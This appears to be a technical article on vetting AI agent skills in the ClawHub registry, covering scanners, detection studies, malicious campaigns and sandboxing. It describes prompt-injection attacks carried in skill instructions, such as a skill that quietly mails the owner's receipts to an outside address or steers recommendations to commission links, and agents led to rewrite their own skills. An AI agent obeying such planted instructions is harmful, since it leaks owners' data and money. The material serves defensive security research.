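In an ordinary software package, a harmful act has to appear in code somewhere, even if the package downloads that code later, but a skill can instead use written instructions to get the agent to carry out the act. Suppose someone publishes a copy of Receipt Sorter with one extra sentence telling the agent to send every receipt to an "archive" address. The script is unchanged, so its hash, patterns and data flows are too. The agent still reads receipts and sends email, as it does with the original. A checker must decide whether a user who wanted a receipt sorter would expect the extra email, and the address could belong to a genuine backup service.

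Many skills contain almost no code for a scanner to examine. Of the 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues collected on 31 May 2026, only about 10% included a code file, and about 80% had no files besides their instructions. English instructions also lack the fixed rules that define what each statement in a programming language does, so their effect depends on the model that reads them, the other instructions in its context and the owner's request.

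A skill can also cause harm without a malicious author. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill, written in good faith, that directs an agent to a command-line tool that wipes a live system if run with the wrong option. No malware scanner would flag such a tool, because administrators use it every day. Koc and colleagues therefore argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose, requested authority and runtime context fit together.

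### Reading closely only where it seems necessary

A registry that can't read every skill closely can use quick checks to choose which ones to read. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a detector with three layers. The first combines about 60 pattern rules with counts of risky operations in the code. It also checks whether the skill's name resembles that of a popular skill, and whether its instructions use urgent or secretive language. These signals produce a score between 0 and 1, and skills that score below 0.3 pass. On a small computer costing $440, this layer processed 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes and held back 6,871, or about 14%.

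In the second layer, a language model answers four separate questions about each remaining skill and gives each answer a risk score. SkillSieve then computes a weighted total. This table uses Hou and Yang's weights, with invented scores for Receipt Sorter and the copy with the extra sentence.

| Question | Weight | Receipt Sorter | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the instructions depart from the stated purpose? | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
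| Does the skill ask for permissions it doesn't need? | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Does it conceal actions or bypass safeguards? | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Do the scripts and commands contradict the description? | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Skills with a total of at least 0.4 go to the third layer, so Receipt Sorter passes and the copy does not. The largest weight is 0.35, so a skill can't reach 0.4 on one question. One real skill scored 0.95 on the last question because its instructions called for outside programs while its script folder was empty. That score added only 0.14 to its total, so the rest had to come from the other questions.

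SkillSieve's third layer is a jury of three language models from different companies. If they agree, their verdict is final. Otherwise they read one another's evidence and vote again. SkillSieve then labels the skill malicious if at least two models vote that way. If two call it safe and one still disagrees, SkillSieve holds the skill for a human reviewer, because Hou and Yang consider a missed threat worse than a false alarm.

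SkillSieve's two language-model layers cost about $0.04 for each skill that reaches them. Only 14% do, so the average is about $0.006 per skill. Hou and Yang estimate that checking the whole archive this way would cost $297, compared with $496 for running a single model on everything. However, the language models never check the 86% of skills that the first layer passes, and a harmful request in calm, ordinary English may trigger none of that layer's rules. SkillSieve also doesn't run the skills it checks or cover compiled programs.

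MalSkills, another research detector from 2026, extends data-flow analysis to the instructions. It uses parsers and a language model to extract sensitive operations from a skill's scripts and prose, then builds a graph of how data passes between them. In the altered copy of Receipt Sorter, such a graph could link the receipts folder to the archive address, even though the link is written as a sentence rather than code.

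### How ClawHub checks skills

The Hacker News reported that ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February 2026, after several reports had found hundreds of malicious skills in the registry. In the process OpenClaw announced, ClawHub packed each new skill into an archive file and looked up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database had no Code Insight verdict, ClawHub uploaded the whole skill for analysis. ClawHub automatically approved "benign" skills, kept "suspicious" ones available with a warning and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. OpenClaw cautioned that a carefully written prompt injection would not show up in a database of known threats.

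ClawHub also promised to rescan every active skill daily. A rescan can catch a file that analysts have identified as malware since the last check. It is less useful against a skill that fetches its instructions from a website, because the website can change while the skill's files stay the same.

By June, OpenClaw had redesigned the process with NVIDIA so that skills were checked before publication. Three scanners now examined each new version: ClawHub's own pattern rules, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive powers and mismatches between purpose and behaviour. ClawScan, an AI agent built on OpenAI's Codex, then reviewed their results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It replaced Code Insight in giving the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and SkillSpector's findings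 were only advisory. OpenClaw considered this step necessary because the scanners seldom flagged the same skills.

ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose and whether the author has disclosed them. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to the owner's machine using the owner's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan labelled it clean because the skill does this openly. Another skill openly promoted ways for automated browsers to get past bot detection. ClawScan labelled it malicious even though it may not harm the person who installs it, so the label also covers tools for abusing other people's systems.

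ClawScan, which OpenClaw released in July for anyone to run, is meant to find mismatches between a skill's description and its code. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) demonstrates it on a test skill by the security firm Trail of Bits. The skill is described as summarising a spreadsheet file, but it also prints every environment variable, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. According to ClawHub's *Skill Publish* listing, ClawScan doesn't execute the skills it reviews, so it can't observe what a skill downloads or does during a task.

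The list of scanners has changed again since then. In September, OpenClaw's user guide, *Security Audits*, included a new scanner, A.I.G, which was made by the Chinese company Tencent and looks for vulnerable patterns in instructions. The guide still listed VirusTotal, but only as a source of supporting evidence. By late November, OpenClaw listed the parts of a public audit as SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis, without VirusTotal. The guide doesn't mention daily rescans of skills either. OpenClaw does not appear to have announced that it stopped using VirusTotal or rescanning skills daily, so it may still do both without saying so publicly.

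Users now see a status for each skill and a separate risk level based on how much power the skill would have when used as intended.

| Audit status | Meaning for the user |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | Take extra care; there is a high-impact concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending or Error | The audit has not finished or has failed |

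Receipt Sorter would probably get "Review" with medium risk, because it can send email from the owner's account.

When a scan finds a version malicious, ClawHub blocks it and notifies the publisher, who can download the results, fix the problem and submit a new version. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe findings can also lead to a moderation hold, which may hide the publisher's existing listings and any later ones until a review. ClawHub can lift the hold if the finding was a false alarm. It also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher above a set threshold can receive an automatic warning, and may lose the account automatically if the next scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result.

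Users can bypass these checks. The OpenClaw agent can install skills from a code repository, a local folder or an outside catalogue, which OpenClaw labels "Not scanned by ClawHub". OpenClaw also has an installation option for acknowledging ClawHub's risk warning. ClawHub's audit therefore controls what the registry distributes, but each owner decides what an agent installs.

### Proof-carrying code

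All these methods leave the checker to search for signs of harm. In proof-carrying code, the author instead has to demonstrate that the program is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the idea in the 1990s, and Necula set it out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It works in five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy in formal logic, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
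2. A tool goes through the program and produces a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The host generates the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program without monitoring it for breaches of that policy.

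The host needn't trust the author or know who they are. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a small program can check one mechanically. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Each filter needed only one check, which took one to three milliseconds, and then ran faster than filters protected by the usual methods.

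Jansen and Karygiannis identified several obstacles to wider use. Hosts and authors needed a standard way to write policies, authors needed tools to produce proofs automatically, and the proofs could be very large. In *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (2001), Necula and Shree Rahul reduced the size by replacing full proofs with short hints that guide the host's checker. For programs compiled from Java, the hints averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs.

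Stating the policy is the harder problem. Receipt Sorter's author could prove that the script never writes outside one folder, but nobody has a formula for "sends only the emails that the owner would want", and the skill's instructions have no formal meaning from which to prove it. Proof-carrying code could therefore establish limits on a skill's scripts but not on its instructions. The altered copy of Receipt Sorter would pass with the same proof because its script is identical.

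### State appraisal

A dishonest host could change a mobile agent's data without changing its code, and checking the code would not detect this. William Farmer, Joshua Guttman and Vipin Swarup proposed a remedy in *Security for Mobile Agents: Authentication and State Appraisal* (1996). The agent's author and its owner each supply a function that examines the agent's current data and calculates which privileges the agent should request. The host runs these functions when the agent arrives, then decides under its own policy what to grant. This lets the author prevent a corrupted agent from misusing the author's name, and lets the owner limit what the agent may do on the owner's behalf.

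Suppose the hotel-booking agent travels between hosts with a customer's order for two rooms at no more than €300 a night. The author's function could check that the number of rooms is positive and that the total equals rooms times price times nights. The owner's function could refuse booking rights if the order exceeds five rooms. If a dishonest host changes the order to 200 rooms, the agent arrives at the next host without the right to book anything. If the host changes the order to three rooms and corrects the total, the agent passes both checks.

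This example shows the limitation that Jansen and Karygiannis described. An agent's data can take an enormous number of forms, and the agent's author can foresee obvious corruption more easily than subtle corruption. The problem is greater for an agent driven by a language model, because its data includes conversations and notes in ordinary language. A function can easily check that a price is below €300, but to tell whether a paragraph of notes contains a planted instruction, it would need the same kind of judgement as a model that reads skills.

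### What no checker can decide

Better tools can't remove every error, because no checker can correctly classify every program as safe or harmful. Fred Cohen made this argument about viruses in *Computer Viruses* (1984). If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the result is "safe", and stops if the result is "harmful". Either result would be wrong. The same argument applies to any kind of harm that a program can do or not do depending on the checker's result.

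Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a file contains a certain phrase, which a tool can always determine. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but even a single kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, which is too many to try.

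These results rule out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A useful checker can give up one of those properties. It can miss some malware, as pattern matching does, and still stop a great deal. Or it can return "don't know", in which case a cautious platform refuses the program. Such a checker never approves a program that breaks its stated rules, but the platform also refuses some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, for example, a host rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof, even if the program is safe.

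Platforms can refuse fewer harmless programs by accepting only languages that are easy to analyse. The Linux kernel does this for eBPF programs, small extensions that users load into it. Before the kernel loads a program, a verifier traces the possible paths through it. The verifier rejects any program that it can't show to be safe, including harmless ones that are too complicated. ClawHub applies a similar but simpler rule by rejecting every skill that contains a compiled Python file. It will do so until Tencent fixes A.I.G, whose current version can't inspect these files.

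A platform could go further and allow skills to use only a short list of fixed actions, such as reading a chosen folder, adding a row to a spreadsheet and emailing a contact the owner has picked. Receipt Sorter would fit this format, and a simple program could check every address it sends data to. Many other skills would not fit, because they rely on the agent to interpret loosely worded instructions and work out the steps.

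## How much malicious code do the checks catch?

Platforms that accept skills with free-form instructions have to rely on checkers that make mistakes. Researchers measure these mistakes with recall, the share of malicious skills that a checker flags, and precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious. Recall is hard to measure in a live registry because nobody knows how many malicious skills are in it. Researchers either count the ones they can confirm, which gives a minimum number, or test checkers on already labelled skills, which may differ from what attackers write next.

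### From 98,380 skills to 157

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected every skill they could in January from two community registries that did not vet their listings. They then narrowed the collection in three steps.

| Step | Skills left | Share later confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
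| Behaved suspiciously in a test run | 762 | 21% |
| Two researchers judged the skill malicious | 157 | |

In the first step they searched the scripts with fixed rules and used a language model, GPT-5.2, to look for hidden or manipulative instructions. Next they ran all 4,287 candidates in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. They ran each skill for up to 60 seconds and tried it with three to five inputs. A skill went to human review if, for example, it sent a fake key to an outside address or contacted a site that its documentation didn't mention. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers cleared were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The registries later removed all 157 skills that the reviewers had confirmed as malicious.

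Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for the whole process, against at most 1.1% for the strongest static scanner they compared. This comparison exaggerates the gap. They measured the 99.6% on a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, and drew the malicious half from the 157 skills that the process itself had confirmed as malicious. The 1.1% appears to describe the full collection, where only one skill in 627 was malicious. The process also has two people read each suspicious skill. Without them, the patterns and the test run combined would have had a precision of about 20%.

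The 157 confirmed malicious skills are also a minimum. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they judged that 93.2% contained a dormant trigger, meaning a harmful step that runs only under a condition the 60-second run had not met. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same shares held for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,900 more skills would be malicious, and the precision of the pattern search alone would be about 95% instead of 3.7%. But nobody saw those triggers fire, and legitimate software also contains steps that run only under certain conditions, so the true precision could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

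One publisher published 85 of the 157 skills. Each of these posed as a tool from a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines, so a single rule matching those lines would have caught more than half of the confirmed cases. A scanner can therefore reach high recall on such a collection by recognising one campaign.

The count also depends on what researchers look for. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,132 skills collected from the same two registries a month earlier and found that 26.1% were "vulnerable". This category combined malicious code, careless code and merely risky patterns, because their detector could not reliably tell them apart. Only 5.2% of the skills contained a pattern that the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

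### Which attacks static checks miss

A single recall figure can hide large differences between types of attack. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a static scanner that looks for dangerous keywords, unusual byte patterns, paths from sensitive data to the network, odd combinations of software libraries, and code that doesn't fit the skill's description. They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by adding an attack to a real, harmless skill. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills, and 63% of its flags were correct. The table gives its results for ten of the sixteen types of attack.

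| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the owner's data out | 28 | 93% |
| Code concealed inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Undisguised harmful command | 29 | 83% |
| Using up the machine's resources | 6 | 67% |
| Installing a lasting backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Running a compiled program | 19 | 42% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Downloading and running a script | 29 | 28% |
| Tampering with the machine's settings | 9 | 22% |
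| Destroying files on the machine | 11 | 0% |

The scanner did best on attacks that leave a distinctive structure in the code, such as a path from a password file to a network request. It never detected file destruction, because a harmful skill deletes files with the same commands as a legitimate clean-up script, and the code doesn't show whose files they are or whether the owner wanted them deleted. The scanner caught prompt injections only when the instructions also included a block of code.

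With only eleven samples, a scanner that detected 24% of such attacks would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. But Chen and colleagues explained the failure by showing that none of the scanner's five tests responds to ordinary file operations. A larger sample would therefore probably not change the result much.

They also ran the scanner on 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The highest-scoring skills were mainly legitimate security tools, the same kind of software that had filled the reviewers' queue in the earlier study. This run covered only the instruction files because downloading every script would have taken too long, so it may have missed attacks in the scripts.

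### What a test run adds

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much static findings and a test run each contribute. Its system, published in November, has an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, run a skill in a sandbox. The agent is told to skip any step that would do real harm and to record what it skipped, so a skill that asks it to upload a private key leaves evidence without the key being uploaded. A group of language models then reads the skill and the results and gives a verdict.

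The researchers developed the system on 560 skills and tested it on another 140, of which 80 were malicious. They repeated the test with different evidence and ran existing scanners on the same skills.

| Method | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with the skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Files and test run | 63 | 5 |
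| Files, static findings and test run | 68 | 5 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner without a language model | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |

The test run made the biggest difference, raising recall and removing most of the false alarms. Static findings alone made the models so cautious that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills, but adding them to the test run helped find five more. Cisco's scanner with a language model found as many malicious skills as the full system but raised eight times as many false alarms. Its model was much smaller, however, so the difference isn't due to the method alone.

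One of the false alarms was a research tool. Its instructions included the vendor's own installation command, and its script used an access key for its intended service. The test run found nothing malicious, and the system labeled the command benign in part of its report. Its final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100. Legitimate skills often install software and use keys, so similar mistakes are likely.

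The test has several weaknesses. Each skill ran only once, although the agent might act differently another time, and none of the skills was written to evade this particular system. The labels are also uncertain. Two thirds of the harmless skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for security. The rest came from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection that labels ClawHub's most downloaded skills harmless because they passed the registry's own screening. Some "false alarms" could therefore be malicious skills that ClawHub had missed.

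Speed is another obstacle. The language models took an average of 156 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight processors. At that rate, checking ClawHub's 68,000 skills one after another would take about four months, not counting the test runs.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned 134,934 skills for about $34. A small language model picked out the five passages in each skill to which it gave the most attention, and a larger model assessed only those. Two reviewers then examined 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and classed 80 as tools for attacking other systems, which may have legitimate uses. Another 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes the attack tools and the 121 disputed skills.

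Of 65 malicious skills from this review, the new detector found 62, NVIDIA's SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's scanner found 10. The comparison favours the new detector because the sample contained only skills that either it or the same large model reading the full text had flagged. This excluded any malicious skill that only SkillSpector could recognise. In a laboratory test on 21 skills with planted attacks, the new detector found 11.

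*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, so researchers can test a detector on sources it was not trained on. The results show a similar trade-off to the Cisco tests. Detectors trained on examples catch most malicious skills but also flag many harmless skills of unfamiliar kinds, while ready-made scanners raise fewer false alarms but miss far more malicious skills.

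### When malicious skills are rare

How much false alarms matter depends on how many skills are malicious. ClawHub had many in late January and early February 2026. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi reports auditing all 2,857 skills then in the registry and finding 341 malicious ones. A single campaign accounted for 335 of them, which is also the number in the early records of malicious ClawHub skills.

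The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools and automatic updaters, and 29 had names similar to those of ClawHub's own software. Their documentation told users to install a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824.

Consider a scanner with 90% recall that wrongly flags 4% of clean skills. Its precision is:

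precision = (0.90 × malicious skills) / (0.90 × malicious skills + 0.04 × clean skills)

The table applies this formula to Koi's first count, the 157 confirmed skills from the field study, and the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labelled malicious at the end of May.

| Collection | Malicious skills | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, early February | 341 of 2,857 | 307 | 101 | 75% |
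| ClawHub, 31 May | 206 of 67,453 | 185 | 2,690 | 6.4% |
| Two community registries, January | 157 of 98,380 | 141 | 3,929 | 3.5% |

The scanner is the same in every row, and only the share of malicious skills changes. A registry that removes malicious skills and gains harmless ones therefore makes its scanner's flags less reliable. The three counts used different methods, so they are only a rough guide to how common malicious skills were. The skills from the campaign in the February row also used nearly identical tactics, so a real scanner would probably have caught almost all of them or almost none, instead of 90%.

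The same arithmetic applies to the hybrid system, which had 93% precision in a test where more than half the skills were malicious. With its recall of 85% and five false alarms per 60 clean skills, it would produce about 133 correct flags and 8,185 false ones in the collection of 98,380, a precision of 1.6%. Because the test included only 60 clean skills, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Even at 3%, more than 95% of the flags would be wrong.

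A scanner with low precision can still reduce the work of human review. In the January example it produces 4,070 flags, which a person could review in about 1,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. Reading the whole collection would take almost 25,000 hours, so the registry would save 96% of the work and still find nine out of ten malicious skills. But if it blocked every flagged skill without a review, it would reject 28 clean skills for each malicious one. For at least half of the blocked skills to be malicious, a scanner with this recall could wrongly flag no more than about one clean skill in 700.

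### Do scanners disagree because they are wrong?

Two studies measured how often ClawHub's scanners give different results for the same skill, and each used a different reference to judge the results.

| | Koc and colleagues | Xiong and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Skills compared | 67,453 | 61,990 |
| Date of the data | 31 May 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| Scanners | VirusTotal, pattern rules, SkillSpector | VirusTotal, pattern rules, a language-model scanner |
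| Flagged by at least one | 35,600 | 24,148 |
| Flagged by all three | 468 | 446 |
| Reference | ClawHub's automated verdict | Two people's judgement of 180 skills |

In Xiong and Zhang's data, scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38% of the total, with at least one scanner flagging the skill and another clearing it. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. Scanners also disagree about skills in other registries. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh and found only 33 that all five flagged.

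Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they inspect different things. VirusTotal mainly checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and powers that could be dangerous. Their flags divide in a way that fits this explanation and that random mistakes would not produce. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 that it labelled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

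ClawScan's verdicts can't show whether either scanner is right, because ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it gives its verdict and so isn't independent of them. ClawScan and SkillSpector also both use language models and may share the same blind spots. Koc and colleagues, who work for the organisations behind these two tools, acknowledge this and call the verdicts "silver" labels rather than a human-checked gold standard. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan based its verdict on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history.

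Xiong and Zhang used human labels as the reference. Two reviewers with five and seven years of experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases they disagreed on. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, whether about privacy, money or something else.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that reviewers upheld |
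|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Pattern rules | 22% | 75% |

Many of these misses reflect differences in purpose. The reviewers' idea of a concern was much broader than malware, and a malware scanner isn't meant to flag privacy problems. Purpose is a weaker explanation for the language-model scanner, which can read a skill's instructions and purpose but missed 39% of the concerning skills. It also doesn't explain why 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged were concerning. If the three scanners together covered the reviewers' concerns and each worked well, few concerning skills would get past all of them. Part of the disagreement is therefore error, although the sample is too small to say how much. The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 for which Xiong and Zhang could match the scanned version exactly to archived files, so the percentages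 may not hold for the whole registry.

A majority vote wouldn't solve the problem, because it would dismiss 82% of the flagged skills in the larger study, including any malware that only VirusTotal had recognised. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show what each scanner examined, and in which version, instead of combining the results into a single badge. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label disputed skills on separate points, such as hidden instructions, the handling of passwords and the powers a skill requests. Developers could then test each scanner on the points it is meant to check.

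### What passed ClawHub's scans

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the registry had begun scanning its skills. It found five malicious skills that were still available. Three delivered password-stealing programs, and two used their users' agents to make money for someone else. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 did not publish how many skills it had examined, so its findings don't show how often the scans miss malicious skills.

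**Skipped content.** Scanners limit the size and types of file they process so that a few unusual files can't hold up the whole queue. One of the five skills had its harmful part in a file that many scanners would skip because of these limits. The security firm JFrog had described the skill publicly in March, but in mid-May its VirusTotal result was still clean and users could still download the skill.

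Treating unexamined content as if it had passed the checks is a mistake. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries mark missing or unreadable content as unresolved and send it to a separate queue. ClawHub's ban on compiled Python files is stricter. Both rules delay some honest authors, whose files may be large or unusual for good reasons.

**Content that changes after approval.** Two of the five skills posed as assistants for stock traders and used the same trick as the February campaign. They sent users to an outside web page for a "prerequisite", so the password-stealing program was not in the skill that ClawHub scanned. One of the two had received a "Pass". Another skill, money-radar, gave advice on financial products and downloaded its list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change the advice at any time without submitting a new version.

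Rescanning a skill's files and checking their fingerprints can't reveal a change to a web page that the skill reads later. Unit 42 advises organisations to monitor which addresses a skill contacts and compare them with its documentation. This would expose an undisclosed address, but it would miss a harmful change to the content at a disclosed one. To guard against that, the platform would have to forbid skills from taking instructions from external sources, or limit the addresses they can reach while running.

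Skills could change after approval before AI agents existed. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. One weakness it listed in Amazon's vetting was that developers could make changes on their own servers after a skill was approved. AI agents add a new variant of this problem because they can rewrite their own skills. Truong-Le and colleagues describe research in which malicious instructions caused an agent to insert harmful steps into a harmless skill it had already installed. The proposed remedy is to store skills in folders that the agent can read but not change.

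Money-radar compared banks and brokers, as its description promised, but it also told the agent always to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It could steer users towards whichever products the publisher chose without any malicious code, so a malware scanner would have nothing to find.

A registry can deal with such cases only by deciding what it will not distribute. Koc and colleagues point to antivirus companies' category of "potentially unwanted applications", which covers programs that are not malware but that many users would reject. ClawHub already applies a similar idea by blocking tools that evade websites' bot detection. A ban on undisclosed commissions would have covered money-radar, and a reviewer or a language model could have enforced it because the instruction to use the links was in the skill's text.

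The last of the five skills is harder to cover with such a rule. It had many owners' agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool, which its operator used to launch a new token. According to Unit 42, the operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could then sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' coordinated buying for real demand. A reviewer who looks at this skill alone sees a request for payment, which many honest skills also make. The fraud depends on what hundreds of copies do together and what the operator does afterwards, and much of the loss falls on people who never installed the skill.

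## What does a sandbox enforce, and how do the kinds differ?

A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach while it runs, so it still applies when a skill such as money-radar changes after approval. Suppose Receipt Sorter's script runs in a sandbox that contains only the receipts folder and allows connections only to the exchange-rate service. If someone replaces the script with a malicious one, the new script still can't read the owner's passwords or send the receipts to another site.

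### The kernel and its system calls

An ordinary program can't operate a disk or a network card itself. The processor runs it in a restricted mode and reserves control of the hardware for the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, the program makes a system call, in which it specifies an operation and hands control to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program may open the file, then returns either an error or a number that identifies the file in later calls. Contacting a website takes several system calls, including calls to create a connection point, connect it to an address, and send and receive data.

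By default, the kernel gives a program the rights of the user who started it. Receipt Sorter's script has its owner's rights, so the kernel would let it open the owner's tax returns as well as the receipts. A sandbox adds narrower limits, and the kinds differ mainly in which software enforces them.

An agent's own code is a poor place to enforce access limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares the software that runs an agent to a kernel, and the agent's tools to system calls. Ordinary programs can't alter a kernel's checks unless the kernel has a flaw they can exploit. The paper examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, and finds that all four control file access with the same privileges they use to process input. An attacker who takes over the input-handling code may therefore be able to switch off the file check too.

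### Limits inside the language

Some early sandboxes for mobile agents worked inside the programming language. Jansen and Karygiannis's NIST report describes Safe Tcl, in which a second interpreter screened an agent's commands before the main one ran them. The host could deny a dangerous command or replace it with a safe version. Java checked downloaded code for forbidden uses of data before running it, and a component called the security manager allowed or denied each request for a file or connection.

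*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) places WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, in the same family. A WebAssembly program runs in its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program has no way to request a file.

Software-based fault isolation does something similar for languages such as C, which let a program write anywhere in its memory. A tool rewrites the machine code so that every memory access stays inside the program's own region, for instance by overwriting the leading bits of each address. Several untrusted programs can then share one process, which saves time if they exchange data often.

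Language-based sandboxes suit small extensions better than AI agents, which run whatever a task calls for, such as a shell, a Python script or a PDF converter. Someone would have to rebuild each of those programs for the sandbox. In slides on its own virtual machine software, AWS (2020) listed compatibility and isolation as problems with language-based sandboxes.

### Containers and the shared kernel

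An operating system can restrict a program without changes to the program's code. On Linux, namespaces give a program its own view of files, processes and networks. Seccomp filters block chosen system calls, and Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports without needing administrator rights. A container usually combines namespaces and a seccomp filter with an image, a package that holds the program and the other software it needs.

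When Receipt Sorter opens a receipt in a container, its system call goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel applies the seccomp filter, looks for the file in the container's file tree and opens it. The tax returns aren't in that tree, so a request for them fails. When the script contacts the exchange-rate service, the same kernel makes the connection and applies the container's network rules.

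The host's kernel therefore makes every decision for every container on the machine. A flaw in any system call that the filter allows could give the script control of the host. A strict filter reduces this risk, but gVisor's documentation notes that it must match the particular program, and a filter broad enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Matching a filter to a program is awkward for agents because they choose their programs while running.

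### gVisor's substitute kernel

gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google that puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and contains its own version of Linux's system calls, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It never passes a program's system call through to the host.

When Receipt Sorter opens a receipt, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. According to gVisor, the Sentry can't open the host's files directly, so it requests them through a helper process called the Gofer. The Gofer has slightly more privileges and gets the file from the host's kernel, if the operator has made the receipts folder available. The script reaches the exchange-rate service through the Sentry's own networking code. The Sentry passes the traffic to the host, where the operator's network rules determine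 whether it may leave.

gVisor's developers argue that an attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine, because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. The developers don't really dispute this. Their documentation calls virtual machines the "gold standard" and recommends gVisor for using resources more flexibly. Its main drawback is compatibility, because a program can't use any kernel feature that the developers haven't rebuilt.

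### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Software on the host, called the hypervisor, uses processor features to isolate the virtual machine. MicroVMs leave out most of what an ordinary virtual machine simulates. AWS says its Firecracker offers little more than a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Simulating less makes the machine start faster and leaves an attacker less code to exploit. Kata Containers applies this approach to containers by running each one in its own small virtual machine.

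Inside a microVM, the guest kernel controls whether Receipt Sorter may open a receipt. With Firecracker, the virtual disk is typically one large file on the host. The host's kernel only reads parts of that file and doesn't control access to individual receipts, so the operator has to decide beforehand what to put on the disk. When Receipt Sorter contacts the exchange-rate service, the guest kernel sends the traffic to the virtual network card, and the host forwards or blocks it. The operator should put the network rules on the host, since a script that takes over the guest kernel can change any rules inside the microVM.

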